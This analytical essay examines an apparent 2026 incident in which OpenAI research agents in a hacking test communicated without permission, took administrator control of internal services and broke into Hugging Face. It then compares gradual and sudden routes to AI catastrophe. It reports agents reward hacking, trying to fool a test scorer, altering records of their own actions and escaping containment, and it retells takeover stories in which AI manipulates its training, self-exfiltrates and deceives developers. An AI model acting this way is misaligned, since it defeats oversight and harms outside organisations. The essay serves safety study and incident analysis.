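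Some experts blame the incident on how OpenAI ran its tests, while others blame it on AI's increased capabilities. The incident is one of the better cases for comparing the two explanations because OpenAI has published a record of its own decisions, with dates.

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI documented the incident in its technical report of 26 August. The first warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, although they should have been working separately. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

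On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the company's research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were passing messages there too. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's account of the decision gives no reason. The alert may have seemed harmless once the staff knew it came from a hacking test, since such a test should produce activity that looks like hacking. That would resemble normalisation of deviance, although a single decision does not establish a pattern.

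Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and told the supplier about a flaw in its software. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The people leading the response did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance, even though the team had seen it in May and the responders had seen it in June. They therefore repaired a broken service without asking why agents that should have been working alone were cooperating. The outage may have been a decoy in Turner's sense. The repair held for about a day. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

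Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. It did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July another alert led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

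The response was slow even on the day of detection. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

More than seven weeks passed between the first observation and the decision to stop. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post published the same day, says they "should" have.

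This history fits structural secrecy better than organisational strain. OpenAI says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety incident and security incident, and that the response required several specialist teams. The people who had seen the messages were in a different part of the company from those with the authority to act on them. The technical report describes unclear responsibilities but contains no evidence that responders were overworked.

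Almost all of this information comes from OpenAI. The company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only, so their review cannot confirm what happened in May and June. Official inquiries may reveal more. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

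### How training rewarded the behaviour

Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. When OpenAI reviewed that model's training, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by going outside the limits of a task. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

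A simple model shows how quickly training can strengthen such a shortcut. Suppose each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it succeeds. Then

new odds of a shortcut = old odds × (success rate of shortcuts / success rate of honest work)

If shortcuts succeed 90% of the time and honest work succeeds 30% of the time, the odds that an agent takes a shortcut triple each round. A shortcut that agents use in 1% of attempts at first (odds of 1:99) will appear in 71% of attempts after five rounds. To stop the growth, the developer would have to catch and refuse to reward more than two-thirds of the shortcuts, so that less than 30% of them are rewarded.

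An agent can earn a reward on an impossible task only by taking a shortcut. OpenAI had accidentally included some impossible tasks in training, such as one that depended on files the agent could not reach. The hacking test may have contained many more. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

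According to OpenAI's review, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during one training run, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Anyone who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

The training loop and the organisational failure were connected. The research model was being trained while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. If OpenAI had acted on the May observation, it might have removed this opportunity before more training could reward the model for using it. Missing the warning may therefore have affected the model itself as well as how long the agents went unnoticed.

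OpenAI says only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in July, which seems right. Stronger evidence would require training a similar model without those rewards and giving it the same test.

### A preventable mistake, a warning shot or a step towards takeover

Several security specialists considered the incident preventable. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, blaming "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio, argued that if safety testing depends entirely on the test environment holding, the environment is the weak point, not the model. They commented in early August, before OpenAI published its history of missed warnings, which makes the case that the response was slow much stronger.

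The case for weak separation is more mixed. The agents relied partly on previously unknown software flaws, which no company could have repaired in advance. But a company can arrange its systems so that one flaw is not enough to break the separation. OpenAI now accepts that it should never assume any single control is fully reliable.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In its view, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed, unless developers have proper safeguards. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, because surprising progress is less embarrassing than an alert that staff set aside. But it did publish the embarrassing dates, and Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, described the cause as "a combination" of unexpectedly fast progress and internal shortcomings (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses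 six new safety incidents*).

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was more alarmed. Writing in a personal capacity, she compared the incident with the reward hacking that researchers knew of six months earlier, in which single agents altered a test or looked up an answer. She felt that this incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. The investigators had found about 1,200 agents communicating without permission, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Forlini reports that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and also worked on altering the records of their own actions.

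Cotra forecast that agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She thought such an operation could then grow as the company handed more of its work to AI, but she did not predict a takeover within months.

"More than halfway" is hard to assess because there is no agreed scale for the distance to takeover, and two points six months apart do not establish a trend. The agents were also trying to deceive a scoring program rather than people, they left a long record of what they did, and some refused to take part. But Cotra is concerned that a future group of agents might direct the same effort at human investigators, and the modest damage in July does little to address that concern.

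### Would an older model have done it?

The table compares what each reading implies about an older model in the same setting and about the same model in a better-run setting. This comparison is an inference from the supporters' arguments, which they did not frame this way.

| Reading | Older model, same setting | Same model, better-run setting |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable mistake | Might also have got out | No break-in, or staff stop it early |
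| Warning shot | Probably stays inside | No break-in if safeguards match its abilities |
| Step towards takeover | Cheats alone and on a small scale | Perhaps no break-in this time, but later models are harder to contain |

All three are compatible with the idea that better management could have prevented this incident. They differ more on older and future models.

Anthropic's incidents provide some evidence about less advanced models. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, used what Anthropic called "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords. Axios reports that a "misunderstanding"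 with an outside evaluator had left them with internet access.

These cases favour the specialists' reading, because the models did not need remarkable ability to do harm once people had failed to separate a test from the real world. But the cases are not directly comparable to the July incident, because Anthropic's models had internet access from the start and never had to break out. They had also been told to break into another machine as part of a fictional scenario, and the main failure was that the machines they could reach were real.

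Anthropic's detection was arguably worse. The company took more than three months to find the April incident, and looked only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to. Two of the three victims had not noticed anything. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, which is too rare to find by checking a few hundred runs by hand. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

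Earlier incidents at OpenAI suggest that the behaviour began in weaker forms. In September the company disclosed six more cases in which models concealed mistakes, looked for access they should not have had, put files on the public internet or communicated between supposedly separate environments. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest happened the previous October. OpenAI therefore had many months to discover the problem. None of the six cases was as serious as the July break-in, as one would expect if an existing problem grows worse as models become more capable.

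GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, took the same test and joined in some of the activity, but the research model did most of it. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, so the difference may come from training rather than size. It could also come from how many times each model ran and for how long. Running older models in a copy of the July environment would be a much better way to find out.

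### Would better management have been enough?

OpenAI repeated the hacking tasks on the same model with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Even a reduction that large might not prevent harm. If 700 agents joined an attack before, a hundredth of that is still seven, and one persistent agent might be enough to cause harm.

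The result also concerns a slightly different question, because OpenAI had left out its usual protections to measure the model's full ability to hack. Putting them back would make the model safer but partly defeat the purpose of the test. A better-run version of the test would still have fewer protections than usual inside the model's software and depend more on strong separation and on staff who respond quickly.

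OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI adjusted its retrospective monitoring after the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour, so it may do less well against something new. A day's notice is also much less than the two weeks that the 27 June alert gave. Despite that alert, the staff on duty decided to let the test continue, so earlier alerts would help only if people responded to them differently.

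Chen's "combination" is therefore a fair description, but the two causes explain different parts of the incident. Rising ability helps explain why an environment that OpenAI had tested and trusted stopped being adequate, but not why the people running the response in July did not learn of the observation made in May, or why testing resumed before anyone understood what the agents were doing. Those failures turned a problem inside OpenAI's network into a break-in at another company.

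### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training. It also changed who can stop work, how warnings are passed on and what staff must show before work continues. Several of these changes correspond closely to decisions that went wrong.

The change most relevant to 27 June shifts the burden of proof. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, a burden of proof similar to the one Widnall saw at NASA. If the new rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, the teams should have paused the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents gained some of their most serious access to OpenAI's systems.

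Under the rule, false alarms will now interrupt research. If there are too many, staff may start clearing alerts without looking at them properly, as people do with requests to approve an agent's commands. OpenAI could check for this by counting how often staff declare an alert false and re-examining a sample of those decisions.

OpenAI can also now act faster on a decision to stop. Its systems can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That speed could help a great deal with fast-moving agents, but it would not have helped in June because nobody ordered a stop.

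OpenAI is writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, how serious each kind is and which teams must respond. The rules cover unauthorised coordination between agents, so staff would now have to escalate an observation like the one in May. The company is also clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Requiring separate approval for restarts addresses the mistake of 7 July, as long as the approver knows about earlier warnings.

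Under a new disclosure procedure, any employee may also flag suspected misbehaviour by a model for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases involving other organisations may take longer. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can take it to senior leadership, Fried and Sabin report. Employees can therefore bypass an unhelpful manager, although the company still makes the final decision. The procedure is designed to inform the public about incidents rather than to stop them while they are in progress.

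In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into the stages of research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model now needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. These reviews alone would not have caught the July incident, because the research model was still at the first stage and OpenAI never intended to release it. The incident is a good argument for strict rules at the research stage too.

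The safety documents that OpenAI wants to require for frontier training runs could help there. Ideally they would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

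Even an imperfect safety case might have changed the decision on 7 July to restart the tests, because somebody would have had to explain what the agents had been doing and why the repairs would stop them from doing it again. A careful author would have asked other teams whether they had seen anything similar, and could have learned of the May observation, but a hurried one could have written, truthfully, that the known flaw was fixed. The value of a safety case therefore depends largely on whether the reviewer has the time, independence and authority to reject a weak argument.

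## How these risks compare with sudden capability gains

The July incident involved both rising capability and poor organisation, and it did limited damage. Researchers who study much larger catastrophes disagree about which of the two is more worrying. Some expect many smaller harms to weaken society over years. Others expect one AI system, or several in quick succession, to become too powerful for anyone to control.

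### Gradual routes to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh explains the difference between decisive risk (one abrupt catastrophe) and accumulative risk (many smaller harms) by treating the world as a system of connected parts, such as the economy, politics and the armed forces. A disturbance starts in one part, spreads to others, grows as one failure overloads the next, and may push the whole system past a tipping point. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligence causes the disturbance and can reach almost every part. Each resource it seizes helps it seize more, and nothing counteracts this. In an accumulative catastrophe, many separate AI systems each disturb a few parts. Their effects interact, and the system slowly loses its ability to correct itself, until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

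A simple model shows why the power to recover matters. Suppose a healthy society has 100 points of resilience, AI-related harm destroys 5 points a year, and each year people repair a fixed share q of the damage so far. The total damage D then follows

D(t+1) = (1 − q)·D(t) + 5

and settles at 5/q. (The loop gain here is 1 − q.) If people repair 25% a year, the damage levels off at 20 points, which leaves 80. If they repair only 10%, it levels off at 50. The first society could survive a shock that costs 60 points and the second could not, even though AI does the same amount of new harm in both.

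Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a "perfect storm" in 2040. Manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer know what information to trust, and governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts then grow into wars. The scenario shows how the parts could connect, but it assumes AI much more capable than today's. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and laboratories with little expertise are using AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

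*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to human disempowerment that needs no cyberattack or other trigger. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human work. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to listen to them, but one funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to do so.

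Competition would push firms to replace human workers and decision-makers with AI. A firm that insists on human oversight loses to one that lets AI decide faster, and AI workers are cheap to copy and lightly regulated. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the takeover more likely. Companies that profit can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which removes obstacles to further automation. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. This could happen even if no AI sought power and every system did what its designers intended, so Kulveit and colleagues consider work on aligning individual systems insufficient.

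Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more optimistic about voters' influence. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that if AI hurts most voters economically, an elected government will have to respond. The two sides disagree about whether citizens can still influence a state through voting once it no longer needs their work. Neither side has much evidence, because no state has yet replaced most of its workers with AI.

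Both gradual accounts depend on AI becoming far more capable than it is now, but slowly rather than suddenly. Delusions fed by chatbots, careless review and missed warnings are near-term harms whether or not they turn out to be early stages of either process.

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes both a gradual failure and a sudden one. In the first half, people train AI to pursue what they can measure, which slowly diverges from what they want. A system might reduce reported crime rather than crime, or persuade people instead of helping them work out what is true. ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal was a similarly flawed measure of what people wanted. In the second half, training produces some systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain it. These systems cooperate until a shock such as a war or natural disaster makes many of them fail together.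 By then, people depend on them too heavily to regain control.

Barak calls the combination of causes that he considers the likeliest route to disaster a "hot mess", and compares it to the First World War, which grew into a four-year global conflict that none of the parties intended. One of his examples has roughly six steps:

1. People blame AI for job losses, and public opinion turns against it.
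2. Companies build fewer data centres, computing power runs short, and they reserve it for their most lucrative clients.
3. Terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack.
4. The US government panics and restricts new models to AI laboratories and national security work.
5. China starts an intensive secret programme of its own.
6. One side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

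If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of under 2%. The case for a hot mess therefore requires a great many such chains. Barak doesn't estimate how many there are, and he expects a good outcome overall.

### Sudden routes to catastrophe

The classic argument for a sudden capability gain comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine better than human engineers at designing machines would design a still better one, which would do the same, and so on to an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi (2025), a critic of the argument, summarises it in *Humanity in the Age of AI*.

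Whether the explosion happens depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling needs k times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| k | Second doubling | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
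| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 | 15 months | 18.8 months | 29.3 months |

With k = 1.5, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within four years. In reality, a shortage of chips, electricity or something else would stop them, but perhaps only after many doublings. With k = 2.5, progress slows down even though AI speeds up research.

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily be harmful. The argument that it would be relies on two further claims, which Kasirzadeh attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and almost any goal would give it reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material.

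Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't reliably choose what AI systems will want, because they grow the systems through training and don't design them part by part. They also argue that developers get only one real attempt, because a safety method can work on every AI too weak to take over and then fail on the first that is strong enough, when it is too late to learn from the mistake. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable. As Barak retells it, Sable manipulates its own training to preserve its goals, copies itself out of the company, and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. Eventually its robots and nanotechnology make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

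*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a similar danger that develops in more steps. Each AI agent helps build and align the next, which is more powerful but potentially less trustworthy. Agent 4 deceives its developers and makes Agent 5 even more misaligned. Barak finds this much more realistic than Sable because it relies less on an abrupt jump and takes place inside plausible companies and security agencies. He still considers it unlikely and expects people to see warning signs along the way.

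Barak prefers to imagine a continuous process instead of numbered agents, with the degree of misalignment rising or falling over time. He doubts that it would stay exactly level. Rising and falling misalignment could look alike for several generations of models, as could loop gains just above and just below 1, and faster AI research would leave people less time to tell which was happening.

His optimism depends on what he calls "bounded misalignment". He says today's models may cheat at a task, but generally don't pretend to do it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If he is right, developers can use one model to monitor another with little fear that the two will conspire. The agents in the July incident fit his description in that they mainly pursued a better score. But they also coordinated without permission, so it is risky to assume that separate agents won't work together against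 their human supervisors.

### Warning, correction and control

The table summarises how the two routes differ.

| | Gradual route | Sudden route |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the harm | Many AI systems and the institutions that use them | One AI system, or a rapid series of them |
| Warning | Years, but each sign may look minor | Perhaps months or less, and the AI may hide the signs |
| Correcting errors | Possible until institutions are too weak or too dependent on AI | Possible until the AI can resist, then perhaps never |
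| Who could stop it | Many regulators, employers and voters, none in overall control | A few developers and governments |
| Policies that help | Monitoring in each sector, stress tests, sharing the economic gains | Limits on training, secure computers, the power to halt work quickly |

A long warning period helps only if people notice that something is wrong. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses financial crises to explain why they may not. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. The system seemed robust until reserves fell past a tipping point. Accidents are therefore less likely to prompt timely reform when risk accumulates than when it comes from one powerful AI. A halt in technical progress would also help less, because people could keep building existing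 AI into fragile institutions.

Vredenburgh sees a related problem with the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose governments and companies make 200 separate decisions to deploy AI, and each adds an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Each decision may look worth the risk, but together they create about an 18% chance of catastrophe. It is unclear from the principle whether to judge the decisions singly or together. The same difficulty can arise with sudden capability gains, where each slightly more advanced model adds a little risk.

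Harm from sudden capability gains is easier to prevent in one respect, because few organisations can train frontier models. OpenAI has shown that a developer can halt its most important training run. Nobody has comparable control over how millions of firms use AI, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that limit their use of AI to lose out to those that don't.

For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh proposes central control similar to the nuclear non-proliferation system, with international monitoring of advanced AI and coordinated emergency responses. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She believes governments can combine the two approaches.

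### When one remedy makes the other risk worse

They will be hard to combine when one calls for restricting AI and the other for spreading it. If only a government and a few trusted companies can use the best models, criminals will find it harder to misuse them, and other countries may find them harder to steal. But the government and those companies gain power over everyone else, and courts, journalists and legislators lose a tool for checking what they do. Barak also argues that a failure inside a closed laboratory is more likely to go unnoticed than one in a product with millions of users. In his "hot mess" example, restricting AI after a terrorist attack helps start an arms race.

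Wide access to AI models helps small organisations defend themselves and lets outsiders find faults, but it also gives attackers the same models, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Barak thinks the best argument for pausing training is that it could give safety researchers time to catch up. He warns that companies might compete harder to sell their existing models during a pause. A pause could also entrench today's leaders, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested a bomb. He still wants to keep open the option of a pause that outsiders can verify.

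Other measures reduce both risks. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder whether a terrorist or an AI is behind it. Better monitoring of AI use could deter people whom a refusal would not. Barak gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer who might try an American model if the only risk were a refusal, but not if using it could expose the whole plan. Spare capacity in safety teams also helps with both risks, because problems take time to investigate whether they grew slowly or appeared suddenly.

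### AI that speeds up AI research

Gradual and sudden risks are hardest to separate in AI research, where a feedback loop inside a company could itself produce a sudden gain. The best public evidence on that loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff over eleven weeks, and found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the models made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

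METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the explanation for the acceleration in AI progress. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original. Progress with AI assistance would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without it.

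The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The results come mostly from tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Measurement is also getting harder, according to the full title of a later METR update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

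If AI progress stayed at twice its old rate, it would be fast but steady, whereas an explosion requires each improvement to raise the rate again, as with k = 1.5 in the table of doublings. METR saw no shortage of computing power or data that would prevent an explosion, but Chan and Huamani quote its finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen signs that this could change soon.

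If AI did a share *a* of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, so the remaining work would limit the speedup.

| Share of work AI does instantly | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Increasing the automation of research from 90% to 99% speeds up progress far more than increasing it from zero to 50%. A company could therefore automate half its research with modest results and then see progress surge as it automated the rest.

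The first row uses Anthropic's estimate, from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The real effect on speed could be smaller than 1.35, because work that Claude leads still takes time, or larger, because AI can also speed up work that people lead.

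In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. These projections deserve attention, but they extrapolate from a short trend, and companies tend to automate the easiest work first.

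Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this process, based on AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had published its judgement that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

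The announcement may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, almost four months before the November filing.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Publishing the evidence would help governments judge how close a sudden gain is, but it might also make one happen sooner. Letting independent evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions is a reasonable compromise, though it requires the public to trust the evaluators.

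Competition also drives this loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing as making "closing the loop" its core business plan, on the grounds that it will otherwise lose to its rivals, and concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Yet in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that unchecked self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The incentives that lead developers to cut corners on today's products could therefore also help cause a sudden capability gain.

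### Sceptical claims that later results have overtaken

Some arguments that sceptics made in 2025 are now out of date because of these findings. In November of that year, El Louadi wrote that nobody had observed any of the things an intelligence explosion requires. The table compares four of the claims with the evidence a year later.

| Claim in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
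| Progress shows no acceleration | Overtaken: METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled |
| Progress depends entirely on resources that people control | Largely overtaken: AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration, though people still decide how much computing power to use |
| No AI has improved itself autonomously in a sustained, open-ended way | Not clearly overtaken: AI still can't do the most important parts of training alone |
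| Rising costs and shrinking gains show diminishing returns | Weak evidence even in 2025 |

El Louadi compared annual research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The yearly gain on the test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached full marks.

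El Louadi also argues that talk of superintelligence distracts governments from job losses, surveillance and the power of a few large companies. This is still a good reason not to neglect present harms, but given the new evidence, it no longer justifies dismissing the possibility of a sudden capability gain.

### How a weakened organisation makes a moderate gain dangerous

Slow organisations can make a moderate gain sudden, because more progress happens before they respond:

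progress before a response = pace of progress × delay in responding

Suppose a developer takes two months to evaluate a new ability and change its safeguards. If the pace of progress doubles, four months' worth of progress at the old rate will occur before the developer responds. Overwork that doubles the delay would do as much damage, and both together would allow eight months' worth.

Weak safeguards have an even larger effect. Suppose an AI agent can cause a catastrophe only by getting past a secure test environment, a monitoring team and the defences of outside organisations. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, one serious attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If neglect raises each failure rate to 40%, 64 in 1,000 succeed. The table gives the expected number of catastrophes a year.

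| Failure rate of each safeguard | 10 serious attempts a year | 20 serious attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 1.28 |

If a moderate capability gain doubles the number of attempts, the risk doubles in both rows. That adds one expected catastrophe per century with healthy safeguards and 64 with weak ones. These invented numbers probably understate the risk, because a more capable agent will also get past each safeguard more often. Safeguards may also fail together if the same exhausted staff run several of them.

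The July incident followed this pattern on a small scale, since missed warnings gave capable agents more time. A similar failure would be much more serious if the agents could do more harm, or if the people who would normally respond were busy with a war or a large cyberattack. Accumulative risk can also add to decisive risk, because years of smaller harms could leave society unable to survive a sudden capability gain that it would otherwise have handled. The final event would look sudden to anyone who had not been watching the decline.

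### Are gradual harms recoverable, and is the idea too vague?

Many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future, so accumulative risk may not be existential. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread around the world, but it gives little reason to think the harm would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

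Kulveit and colleagues reply more convincingly that even the worst regimes in history relied on people, so people kept some influence over them, and a regime that failed to meet basic needs eventually fell. If AI did the work and the policing, that limit might disappear. This reply applies only once AI can replace most human labour. For today's systems and their close successors, the objection is largely right about extinction, but a harm that society recovers from can still ruin many lives.

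Critics also say that the accumulative view is too complex to be useful, because nobody can track how so many small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it encourages people to monitor how harms interact and to look for early signs of instability. That may make the view useful to regulators, but it doesn't show how the hypothesis could be proved wrong. Supporters could attribute almost any disaster to the AI harms that came before it, and if no disaster came, they could say that the threshold hadn't been reached yet.

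The hypothesis becomes testable if its supporters say in advance which measure of resilience should fall, and by how much. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to refine it but leaves the thresholds for later work. Vredenburgh suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks have used since the financial crisis, in which a bank must show it could meet its obligations after a severe shock. A hospital could similarly switch off its AI tools for a day, measure how well staff cope, and repeat this each year. If staff coped just as well after years of growing reliance on AI, that would count against the claim that AI was eroding the hospital's resilience.

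## What evidence would tell the explanations apart

If reported AI incidents doubled next year, that would do little to tell the explanations apart, because both predict rising incidents until a sudden capability gain happens. People who blame feedback loops, competition and strained organisations expect the rise because the use of AI is growing faster than anyone's ability to check it. Those who expect a sudden gain also expect more incidents before it arrives, since more capable models can do more damage.

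### Which observations should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should count. For a given kind of harm, it can compare the near-term account with the sudden-gain account:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the near-term account is right) / P(observation if the sudden-gain account is right)

The table starts from even odds and uses invented probabilities.

| Observation | Probability on near-term account | Probability on sudden-gain account | New probability of near-term account |
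|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents rise | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| An older model does the same harm in the same setting | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Only the newest model does the harm, in every kind of organisation | 10% | 60% | 14% |

A rise in incidents is very likely on either account, so seeing one should barely change anyone's view. Ten yearly rises in a row would bring the probability only to 63%, even if each counted as independent evidence. If the near-term account is true, the result with the older model is less likely than a rise in incidents, but it is much stronger evidence because it is four times as likely on one account as on the other.

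Supporters of each account should write down how likely they think each result is before they see what happens, since almost any result can seem predictable afterwards. They should also count each event only once, so ten news stories about one break-in count as one observation.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct tests change either the model or its surroundings and leave the other alone.

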